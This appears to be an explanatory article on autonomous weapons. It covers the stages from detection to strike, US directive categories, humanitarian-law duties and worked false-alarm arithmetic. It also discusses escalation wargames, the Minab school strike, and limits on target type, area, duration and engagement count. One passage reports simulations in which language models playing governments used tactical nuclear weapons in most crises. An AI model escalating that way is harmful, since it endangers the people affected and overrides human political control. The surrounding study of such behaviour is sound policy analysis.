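# Limiting what autonomous weapons may engage, and keeping detection from becoming a strike without authorisation

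## How a weapon gets from detection to strike

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets (use force against them) without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons are decades old. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives as examples landmines, guns that defend warships against missiles, systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets, and certain loitering munitions (armed drones that circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack). According to the paper, except for mines, armed forces today use such weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC also sees armed forces widening the range of targets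 and the situations of use, and bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into targeting.

Several separate tasks come between a sensor's signal and a strike on an object. The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, is a convenient example because either a sailor or a computer can fire it. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file, describes a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire. The search and tracking radars sit in a dome on top of the gun. The Phalanx is the ship's last layer of defence, and the Navy automated it because it has to respond faster than a human can, as Kunstmann explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025).

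### From search to assessment

A 2000 U.S. Navy training manual for weapon-radar operators describes the sequence using an imaginary night watch on a cruiser off a hostile coast. Its broader point is that a submarine, a tank and an infantryman all go through the same functions. Authors divide the sequence differently, but eight steps are enough to separate the important tasks.

The first step is search, which takes an area to watch and produces a stream of raw signals. A radar searches actively, by sending out energy and waiting for the echo, while other receivers only pick up what a target emits. A lookout with binoculars also searches, but on a modern warship machines do most of the searching and people decide where and when to look.

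Detection turns those signals into a contact, which is a finding that something is there. Noise makes this difficult, because rain, waves, deliberate jamming and the equipment's own circuits all produce signals. Either a person watching a screen or a program can pick out a contact. The first contact may be very rough. On the manual's cruiser, a receiver picks up a radar emission that gives only a direction, and the crew gets a position once the ship's search radar returns a faint echo along the same line.

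Classification uses the contact's measured features to estimate its type, number, size and, most importantly, identity. The cruiser's equipment compares the emission with radar characteristics in its memory and finds a match with an attack aircraft. A person can also classify a contact by eye. The later Block 1B version of the Phalanx has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's maker, RTX. An autonomous weapon's target profile is the stored pattern that marks something as a target, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. A match means that the measurements resemble the profile, but it doesn't establish what the object is or what it is doing there.

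Tracking takes repeated measurements and produces a course, a speed and a prediction of where the object will be when a shot arrives. Motors keep the sensor on the target by continually correcting its aim. A person can follow a slow target through a sight, but tracking a missile requires a machine. Tracking also affects classification. The aircraft in the manual becomes an imminent threat when its radar switches from a search pattern to following a single target. Ships track many objects that they will never shoot at, including friendly ones, and up to this point the process has produced only information.

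In selection, a person or program chooses one of those tracks as the intended target and a weapon to use against it. The choice is based on the tracks, their classifications, a ranking of the threats, and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. On the cruiser, the officer on watch concludes from the rules that the aircraft is hostile and picks a missile, while on a Phalanx the program picks the threat.

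Authorisation is a decision by a person with authority on whether to permit the engagement. The person bases it on the selected target, the rules, and what they know about the surroundings. The cruiser's officer gives authorisation with the order "batteries release", after the computer has reported a lock on the target and a predicted point of interception. A machine can't authorise anything in this sense. It can apply a permission someone gave earlier by checking whether a target falls within the stated limits, so it matters a great deal how wide those limits are.

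Firing, the step that applies force, requires the permission and an aiming solution. A person or a program can send the trigger signal. Some missiles, including the cruiser's, take guidance commands after launch, but nobody can steer or recall a gun's rounds.

The last step, assessment, uses sensor data from after the shots to judge whether the target is out of action. A person can make this judgement from the displays, and the Phalanx can make it by itself. In an automatic weapon, the result leads back to selection, where the weapon either fires again or goes on to the next threat, so one human act at the start can lead to several engagements.

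### Three arrangements of people and machines

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition. Because it refers to what a weapon "can" do, a weapon that would fire without any action by its operator is autonomous even if the operator is sitting beside it, ready to press a stop button.

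Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, and the definition of lethal autonomous weapons from the United Nations expert group largely follows it. They also think it is too broad. Read literally, it takes in combat dogs and arguably soldiers, along with purely mechanical devices. That is a fair complaint about the wording, though the breadth has a use: who permitted the strike is as good a question about a landmine as about a drone with a neural network. AI is not part of the definition either. Air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons, but they generally run on simple, rule-based software, as the ICRC points out. (The directive leaves mines outside its scope, although its definition fits them. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.)

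From the directive's terms one can draw three arrangements.

| Arrangement | US term | If the operator does nothing after activation | Phalanx example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No strike | Manual mode |
| A person supervises and can stop the weapon | Operator-supervised autonomous | The strike goes ahead | Automatic mode, with an operator ready to override |
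| The weapon acts alone after activation | Autonomous | The strike goes ahead | Automatic mode, with nobody able to step in |

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides what to engage. The operator may select a group, but only a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a discrete group, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of a certain model selects its own targets and is autonomous under the directive.

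Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the crew can no longer choose it. The U.S. Department of Defense still counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. Whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it.

To count as supervised, a weapon must let its operators intervene and end an engagement, even after the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a gun can empty its magazine in some 20 seconds and is firing at a missile seconds away, a supervisor may not be able to do much once firing has begun. Supervision may be more useful earlier, when the operator sees what the gun is tracking.

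A weapon acts alone when nobody is in a position to stop it, either by design, as with a buried mine, or because the radio link has been lost. A supervised weapon can therefore start acting alone in the middle of a mission if it loses its link, with no change to its software. Hepworth and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum of capabilities, and real weapons can fall between the three rows.

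### Activation, authorisation and the mode switch

Activation is the human act that puts a weapon into operation. It's easy to confuse with authorisation because, for some weapons, a single act serves as both. The Phalanx's two modes, as described in the U.S. Navy manual, show the difference.

In manual mode, an operator activates the system and it begins to search, detect, track and evaluate. Activation does not authorise it to fire. When the program identifies a track as a threat, the panel shows a "recommend fire" indication, and the gun fires only if the operator fires it, so the operator authorises each target separately. In automatic mode, the program determines which target is the threat, engages it and works out whether it has killed it, without a separate human decision for each target. Whoever puts the gun into automatic mode authorises it in advance to engage everything the program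 treats as a threat while the mode stays on. The operator can still break off an engagement with a manual override.

The gun, the ammunition and the radar are the same in both cases, but a setting on a control panel determines whether a detected threat leads to a message or to gunfire. The same manual describes a similar choice of modes in the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors and weapons because less than a minute passes between the first detection of an anti-ship missile and the engagement. Depending on the mode, the system either shows the crew a "recommend engage" display or fires the weapons by itself. A description of hardware as "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mode. Operators also need to know the mode, and the US directive requires an interface that makes clear which actions they are responsible for and which the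 system will perform.

Manual mode also has a weakness, because the operator fires on a recommendation with very little time to check it. The operator may have selected the target or merely agreed to it, depending on what else they can see and whether they would ever refuse. Manual mode is semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions, provided the operator actually controls the choice of target, but that classification doesn't indicate how good the decision is.

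### What the law asks of the people involved

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to each of these arrangements. Three of its duties bear directly on the sequence.

- Distinction: parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
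- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

The rules on the conduct of hostilities are mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and in parallel customary law, according to the ICRC's casebook. Queguiner treats Article 57 of the protocol as the primary source on precautions. That article places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. A program may measure and compare, but the ICRC reads the law as requiring a human to judge whether an attack is lawful.

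That makes the timing of the judgement important. When an operator approves each target, they can make the judgement just before the shot, with the target in view. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has to make it after activation. The ICRC therefore argues that each attack begins at activation, meaning the point from which the weapon can select and engage targets without a person. For a Phalanx, that would be the switch to automatic mode, not turning on the radar. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ, and it is also open to question whether several strikes by one weapon are one attack or many. On the ICRC's view, the person who activates the weapon has to answer in advance for every strike it could make in the area and period in which it is active.

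Nobody can do that for an unlimited set of possible strikes. So the first question about any such weapon is which kinds of target it may strike, over what area, for how long and how many times. The second is what stops it from firing without permission.

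## Why the step from detection to engagement matters

Armed forces could put human control at many points, from the choice of where to search to the review of the damage. The case for putting a control between detection and engagement rests on four claims. An operator can correct a detection error but cannot undo a strike. The legal duties of precaution apply to the attack. Holding someone responsible requires a decision that an investigator can trace to a person. Automatic fire can start or widen a conflict before political leaders know of it. These claims are not equally strong, and all face the objection that other people and their software have already made most of the decision by the time anyone asks for approval.

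### Errors before and after the shot

A false contact on a radar screen does little harm. If the crew measures again and finds that the suspected attack craft is a fishing boat, someone changes the label. Once a weapon has hit the boat, better information is useful only to the inquiry. A control placed just before firing can therefore use everything the sensors and the crew have learned so far, while a mistake can still be corrected before it does serious harm.

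How much this step matters depends on the number of false detections, which is easy to underestimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets. Its detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects, so it flags 9 targets and about 10 other objects. If the weapon fires at everything it flags, more than half of its strikes are wrong. The detector's maker could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98.9%, because the detector classified about 989 of the 1,000 objects correctly.

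Now suppose a person must approve each detection before the weapon fires. A careful approver, who has time and a separate view of the object, rejects 90% of the false detections but also 10% of the real targets. A careless approver accepts 95% of true and false detections alike.

| | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
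| Careful approver | 8.1 | 1.0 | 89% |
| Careless approver | 8.6 | 9.4 | 48% |

The ratio of correct to wrong strikes is the product of three other ratios:

(targets ÷ other objects) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) × (approval rate for real targets ÷ approval rate for false detections)

Without an approver, this ratio is 10/990 × 90/1, or about 0.91. The careful approver multiplies it by 9, and the careless one leaves it unchanged. An approver improves the ratio only by refusing a larger share of false detections than of real ones, which normally requires information the detector didn't have. Someone looking at the same blurred image as the software will tend to make the same mistakes.

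The other two ratios matter just as much. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, the same detector with no approver would make 450 correct strikes and 5 wrong ones. This is one reason automatic fire is easier to justify for a ship's gun facing missiles over open water than for a weapon searching a town.

The false-alarm rate can also vary by location. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. Such a model can be wrong with high confidence scores, and neither the model nor its operator can be relied on to detect the errors. If unfamiliar terrain raised the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1% to 5%, the weapon would make about 50 wrong strikes and the same 9 correct ones.

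Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a crew that spends too long confirming an incoming missile can't undo the hit. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a pause where waiting carries little risk, and it weakens as delay becomes more dangerous. ARI's own proposal reflects this. It would have the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems.

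### Law and responsibility

The three IHL duties apply almost entirely to attacks rather than detection. Article 57 requires a party to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. A party can cancel or suspend an attack only if someone can learn of the mistake and stop the strike. A weapon that fires within seconds of detecting something, with nobody watching, leaves no opportunity for this.

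Some campaigners conclude that the law should require a human decision about each attack. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) credits the British group Article 36 with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate, through a series of papers arguing for such control over individual attacks as a requirement of international law. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), however, argues that existing law permits states to use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided that they follow steps like those in NATO's targeting doctrine and that people decide when and how to use the weapon given the conditions at the time.

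Roorda's reading of what the current rules strictly require seems right, since no rule sets how long before a strike a person must judge it. The legal argument therefore supports a human decision before engagement, but it does not settle whether a person should approve each target or give permission in advance within tight limits.

After a wrongful strike, investigators need to find out who decided on it and what that person knew. If an operator approved the target, they can look for the operator's name, the time of approval and what the screen showed. If the weapon fired by itself, the last human decision was to activate it, perhaps hours earlier, and whoever did so never saw the object. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this among the risks of AI weapons, whose opaque decisions may obscure who is accountable.

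A state can close part of this gap with a rule that holds whoever activates a weapon answerable for what it does. Armies already hold commanders answerable for what their subordinates do, and Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine that assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to the commander, whoever carries out the order. Extending this principle to weapons is reasonable if the limits are narrow enough for the person to foresee what the weapon might hit. If the limits are wide, the person would be blamed for a strike that they had no real way to predict.

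An operator can also approve a strike without exercising much judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US statement to the UN expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgement. That operator's name would still be in the log, and the operator might be blamed for errors by designers or planners. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* discusses a positive act of authorisation and a clear path of responsibility as separate elements of control, which makes sense because an armed force can have one without the other. For the approver's responsibility to be meaningful, the record has to show what the approver could see and whether refusal was a practical option.

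### Automatic fire and escalation

A ship that fires on a foreign vessel commits its government, whether a person or a program decided to fire. If a program fires by mistake, the other side sees an attack and may respond before the first government has worked out what happened. If the other side's weapons are also automatic, the exchange could go through several rounds without a political decision. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reviews these worries and notes that some writers call this a "flash war".

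There is no war of this kind to study, so the evidence comes mostly from wargames. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran one with 214 players from military, government, intelligence and academic backgrounds, in 48 teams. The players acted as senior US officials advising the president during a crisis near Taiwan, with Chinese militia boats sailing dangerously close to an American carrier group. The fleet had a new AI defence system that could fire by itself or leave the firing to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy improved combat effectiveness by 25–30%. The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, and others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Each team then recommended rules of engagement, choosing among options that included automatic fire, human firing at targets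 picked by the AI, and holding fire unless the president approved.

In the second half, the president used the system regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the system opened fire on the militia boats and caused many casualties. The teams then had to plan a response to China, which was either trying to calm things down or using the moment to assert control around Taiwan.

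Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the human teams' choices, but China's posture did affect them. The accuracy result is worrying because, if 99% and 70% accuracy mean false-alarm rates of 1% and 30%, the 990 other objects in the worked example would lead to about 10 wrong strikes at 99% accuracy and about 300 at 70%. With only 48 teams, though, the game could easily have missed a modest effect.

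Lamparth and colleagues also estimated that teams which had made aggressive choices in the first half had a 94% chance of making them again after the misfire, against 65% for teams that had begun with de-escalatory ones. But the researchers counted "defend" and even "preserve status quo/deter" as aggressive, and every team experienced the misfire, so there was no comparison group. The game does show experienced people setting firing rules with little regard for a number that should have mattered to them, but it can't show how often automatic fire would start a crisis, or how much this misfire worsened one.

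*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports on an earlier RAND Corporation wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This suggests that a government may have a motive to remove the human decision at the wrong time, because it may want its opponent to believe that it no longer controls the next shot. The study was exploratory, and its conclusions are better read as possibilities than as estimates of how often these things happen.

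Other research points to a calming effect. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that states tend to retaliate less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, according to an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website. The essay also notes that a report by the US research centre CNA predicted that automated systems would be escalatory but offered few empirical cases. These positions are compatible because Lin-Greenberg studied responses to the destruction of uncrewed machines, whereas the danger here is an uncrewed machine killing people without orders.

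Kenneth Payne matched three leading language models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, according to Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that such games are evidence about language models but tell us little about human crises. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tried three versions of a border crisis. The models found ways out of war in two of them, and launched nuclear weapons only after the designers explicitly told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell what caused the difference. The models in these experiments were playing governments, so the 95% figure shouldn't be used to estimate the danger of a gun that mistakes a boat for a threat.

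The mechanism behind the escalation argument is convincing, but the evidence for it is thin. Having a human at the trigger is not enough, because a junior operator can also start a war without telling the leadership. The rule about who may authorise which engagements connects the decision to fire to political leaders. States can also reduce the damage after an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about autonomous systems to lower the risk of escalation.

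### The objection that control lies elsewhere

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who interviewed or spoke with more than 50 military practitioners, objects that people debating autonomous weapons focus too much on the operator and the trigger and too little on how armed forces choose targets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases. Before it begins, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets. The joint force commander then turns political aims into military tasks. Staff analyse, vet, validate, nominate and rank possible targets, then work out which weapon or other means suits each one. The later phases cover assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. Ekelhof writes that intelligence personnel arguably do about 85–90% of targeting.

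In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on an overcast night. Other people have already validated the target, and the pilot receives its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommended weapon. The pilot flies to the release area, a computer suggests when to drop the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the legality of the strike.

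If that is an acceptable way to use force, a final human act achieves much less than the word "authorisation" suggests. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people at many stages, and that the useful question is how the organisation as a whole keeps control of its critical decisions. Some defenders of meaningful human control would accept much of this. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff describes human control as layered over time, through systems, processes and doctrine that reach beyond any single engagement. Hepworth and colleagues go further and want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the intent and constraints but doesn't manage each action.

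Software-generated target lists strengthen the objection. Watson (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that even where people keep formal authority, algorithms increasingly determine which information they see, which targets come first and which courses of action look feasible. An officer who can refuse any target on the list may therefore have no way of knowing which ones to refuse.

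The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how this can happen. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the building on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) say at least 168 people were killed, more than 100 of them under 12. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software that classifies and ranks targets, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people were working in parallel.

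The site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main US targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Target vetting, which checks the underlying intelligence, was optional under US doctrine at the time, and it remains unclear whether anyone vetted this target.

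The Tomahawk was not acting as an autonomous weapon, and the reporting does not establish that software chose the school by itself. The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack, and former officials blamed human failures to update the data. These accounts support the objection, because they mean the school was hit even with the usual human authority in place. An approver who relies on the same outdated record as the target list has no way to tell the bad entry from the good ones. In the worked example, review by such an approver leaves the ratio unchanged.

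More automation might catch some of these errors. The Decoder mentions automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. But in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

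### What a final decision can still do

Ekelhof's account and the Minab strike show that a control at the last step is not enough, but not that armed forces can do without it. Ekelhof doesn't claim that they can, and calls the pilot's role small but not negligible.

The F-16 pilot could drop the bomb without seeing the compound because other people had examined that particular compound. But when a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack anything that matches a target profile, the planners have examined only a category and an area, not the particular vehicle that the sensor will pick out an hour later. All the earlier work on intelligence and rules still has to be applied to that vehicle between detection and engagement, and if no person applies it, the program does.

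Some facts also arise only after planning ends. A bus may stop beside the target, or soldiers may start to surrender. Careful planning cannot account for these events, so either someone has to check shortly before the strike or the limits have to be narrow enough to make such surprises unlikely. At Minab the problem was old information, and a late check would have helped only if the approver had looked beyond the database, for example at satellite images, which had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. How often people use a late check well, under time pressure and with a machine recommending the strike, is a separate question that experiments have studied.

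The strongest practical argument against a late human decision is that the communications link may be lost. ARI concedes that a weapon that needs approval becomes useless when jamming cuts its communications, and adds that nobody can then recall the weapon if it is making a mistake. The Modern War Institute piece adds that approving every attack gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. These are real drawbacks, but they are also reasons to rely more on restricting beforehand what the weapon can encounter.

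In the worked example, suppose planners confine the weapon to an area that holds the same 10 targets but only 90 other objects. Without an approver, the expected result is now 9 correct strikes and 0.9 wrong ones, slightly fewer wrong strikes than the careful approver allowed across the whole area. Adding the careful approver reduces the expected number of wrong strikes to 0.09 and correct strikes to 8.1. The careless approver barely changes the result, so a force that doubts how well its operators can check targets has even more reason to keep the area small.

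## Limits on target types, area, time and number of engagements

Besides restricting the area, planners can limit the types of target a weapon may engage, how long it stays active and how many times it may engage. Armies already record similar details for minefields. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) is the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN expert group meets. It requires a force that scatters mines from aircraft or artillery to record their location, number and type, when it laid them and how long they take to self-destruct.

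The ICRC wants a new treaty to make limits compulsory for autonomous weapons. The current text of its position paper, dated December 2025, proposes two bans. One covers weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which in the ICRC's view probably includes weapons that go on learning after activation and some swarms. The other covers weapons designed or used to target people. Every other autonomous weapon would have to meet several conditions:

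- It attacks only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks.
- Its users limit the duration, the geographic scope and the scale of use, including the number of engagements.
- It operates only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person can supervise it, step in and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, it must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

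The other conditions matter mainly because planners can be wrong about whether civilians are present, and civilians may arrive after planners have checked. Each limit also reduces the number of possible strikes that the person activating the weapon must judge in advance. The ICRC bases its list on existing law but describes the new rules as additional to it, and accepts that states disagree about which limits the law already requires.

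*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups the possible controls into those on the weapon's parameters, those on the environment where it is used, and human supervision. Some limits belong to more than one group. An area boundary, for example, is a setting in the weapon, but its usefulness depends on what is inside the area.

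Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* makes the same complaint about the UN draft of November 2024. The draft would have limited target types, duration, geographical scope and "scale of the operation" (a vaguer phrase than the number of engagements, and one that states continued to negotiate). But it did not clearly require users to understand the weapon and its likely effects in the context of use. Without that understanding, a commander can set all four limits and still not know what the weapon will hit.

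### Target types

A limit on target types is meant to keep the weapon from attacking things that are not lawful targets. A commander may write the limit as a category, such as "enemy battle tanks", but the weapon identifies targets using its target profile. Whether the limit succeeds depends on how closely the profile matches the legal category, and some legal categories have no pattern that a sensor could measure.

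Under IHL, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, military radars, fighter jets and warships usually contribute by their nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if it temporarily houses troops.

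The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, because the status of other objects can change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus's shape and heat signature stay the same, so a target profile based on them can't register the change. Purpose is even harder to detect because it depends on what the enemy intends. If there is doubt, the law also presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian, and a profile match does little to remove that doubt.

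Objects that are military by nature also tend to look different from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of military submarine. But as the ICRC points out, a weapon used against utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Restricting a weapon to certain types of target does not prevent every unlawful attack. An abandoned tank still fits the target type, but destroying it may no longer offer any military advantage. A tank beside a clinic may be a lawful target, but the attacker must not strike it if the expected harm to patients would be excessive. Some military vehicles also resemble civilian ones. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier when they could reasonably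 expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

The restriction also has a military disadvantage, because a truck full of ammunition is a lawful target by use, but the weapon would have to ignore it. An enemy who knew this could move more supplies in ordinary trucks, which would put civilian drivers at greater risk from every other weapon. The attacker could still strike the truck with a weapon whose operator chooses the target, so the restriction is a disadvantage mainly where no operator can see the road. This may help explain why the restriction, which appeared in earlier versions of the UN text, is missing from the 2026 draft report. The ICRC has proposed wording to restore it.

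IHL prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". According to SIPRI (2023), some argue that a whole class of targets can satisfy this phrase, while others dispute how specific the objective has to be when a weapon works from a programmed profile. If the phrase means a particular tank, sending a weapon to find any tank is very hard to justify, however small the area. The ICRC seems to take a middle course, accepting a class as long as the user can vouch for every member of it that the weapon might encounter.

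The ICRC would exclude people as a target type, because whether an attacker may lawfully strike a person can depend on that person's intentions. In an example from its position paper, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but is a lawful target for as long as the act lasts if the motive is to help the enemy. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. Soldiers become protected when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless, which can happen within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look like one preparing to shoulder a weapon. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

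The ban would not protect people inside permitted targets. The wording the ICRC proposed in 2026 covers weapons that react to the presence of a person or whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that recognises tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews, and it would still recognise a tank whose crew was trying to surrender.

### Area

An area limit is a boundary on a map outside which the weapon may not engage. It reduces the ground the weapon can search and lets planners choose ground where few civilian objects resemble the target. This choice can matter more than the size of the area.

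Armed forces can also use a boundary to keep civilians out. The mines protocol requires this for hand-laid anti-personnel mines that do not destroy and deactivate themselves. The force must mark the perimeter, have military personnel monitor the area, and keep civilians out with a fence or other means. It must also clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties. This is much more demanding than entering coordinates, and it is practical only on ground the force controls. The force can therefore set coordinates for a weapon that hunts behind enemy lines, but it can't fence civilians out of the area.

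A geographic boundary fails to protect civilians if they enter the area, or if the weapon leaves it because its navigation fails. A strike inside the boundary can also harm people far outside it by damaging infrastructure they depend on. The ICRC says an attacker must take such indirect harm into account, wherever it occurs, if it is reasonably foreseeable.

Planners could also defeat the purpose of an area limit by setting one very large area. The mines protocol forbids a force from treating several clearly separate military objectives in a populated place, such as a town, as a single objective. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would forbid a commander from making a whole city the target area just because it contains three radars.

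### Time

A time limit sets how long after activation the weapon may engage, or the hour at which it must stop. It reduces the number of objects the weapon encounters and limits how old the planners' information can become. Even a stationary weapon, such as a mine, becomes more dangerous to civilians over time, because refugees return and farmers go back to their fields.

The same time limit lets some weapons search a much larger area than others. In one hour, a fast aircraft with a wide sensor may examine hundreds of square kilometres, while a gun on a ship covers a single patch of sky. Judging whether a time limit is strict therefore requires knowing the weapon's speed and sensor width.

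A crew can keep total exposure the same by reactivating a weapon each time its limit runs out. The limit still has some value, because each reactivation gives a person a chance to review new information and decide not to continue. That benefit disappears if reactivation becomes a routine button press.

The most serious failure is a weapon that remains dangerous after its time limit expires. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions cover this at length.

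### Number of engagements

A cap limits how many engagements a weapon may carry out before it needs new permission. If something goes badly wrong, this limits the damage from one activation. A cap also helps with proportionality, because the military advantage of destroying an object depends on what has already happened. Destroying the tenth radar may matter much less than destroying the first if the air-defence network has already collapsed, while the harm to people living nearby is the same. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may weigh several strikes together if they belong to one concerted attack, such as loitering weapons attacking the radars of a single air-defence system, but the attack must still be a finite event with defined limits.

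Anyone drafting a cap on the number of engagements has to define what counts as one. Counting rounds would be pointless for a gun that can fire hundreds of them at one missile. The ICRC treats each instance in which a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, whether it uses one strike or several at once. If an engagement can instead cover a group, a cap of one could allow a weapon to destroy a column of twelve vehicles. A cap should therefore count targets or limit the size of a group.

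A cap on engagements also has to specify whether it applies to each weapon or to the whole force. A limit of two strikes per drone allows a force of 50 drones to make 100 strikes. A cap doesn't improve target selection, so a weapon limited to two engagements may use both on the wrong objects. Caps suit weapons that search for targets much better than weapons that defend against incoming fire. A low cap could be fatal for a ship under attack, because a gun limited to three engagements would not fire at a fourth missile.

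### A simple model of the limits

A rough calculation shows how the limits work together. Call an object a lookalike if it isn't a lawful target but resembles one closely enough that the weapon could confuse them. Then:

expected wrong engagements = lookalikes per square kilometre × area searched × chance of misclassifying each lookalike

area searched = sensor width × speed × duration

Suppose a weapon flies at 100 km/h for one hour, its sensor covers a strip 1 km wide, and it mistakes 1% of lookalikes for targets. It searches 1 × 100 × 1 = 100 square kilometres. If there are 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre, it passes over about 50 of them. The expected number of wrong engagements is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, or one every two missions on average.

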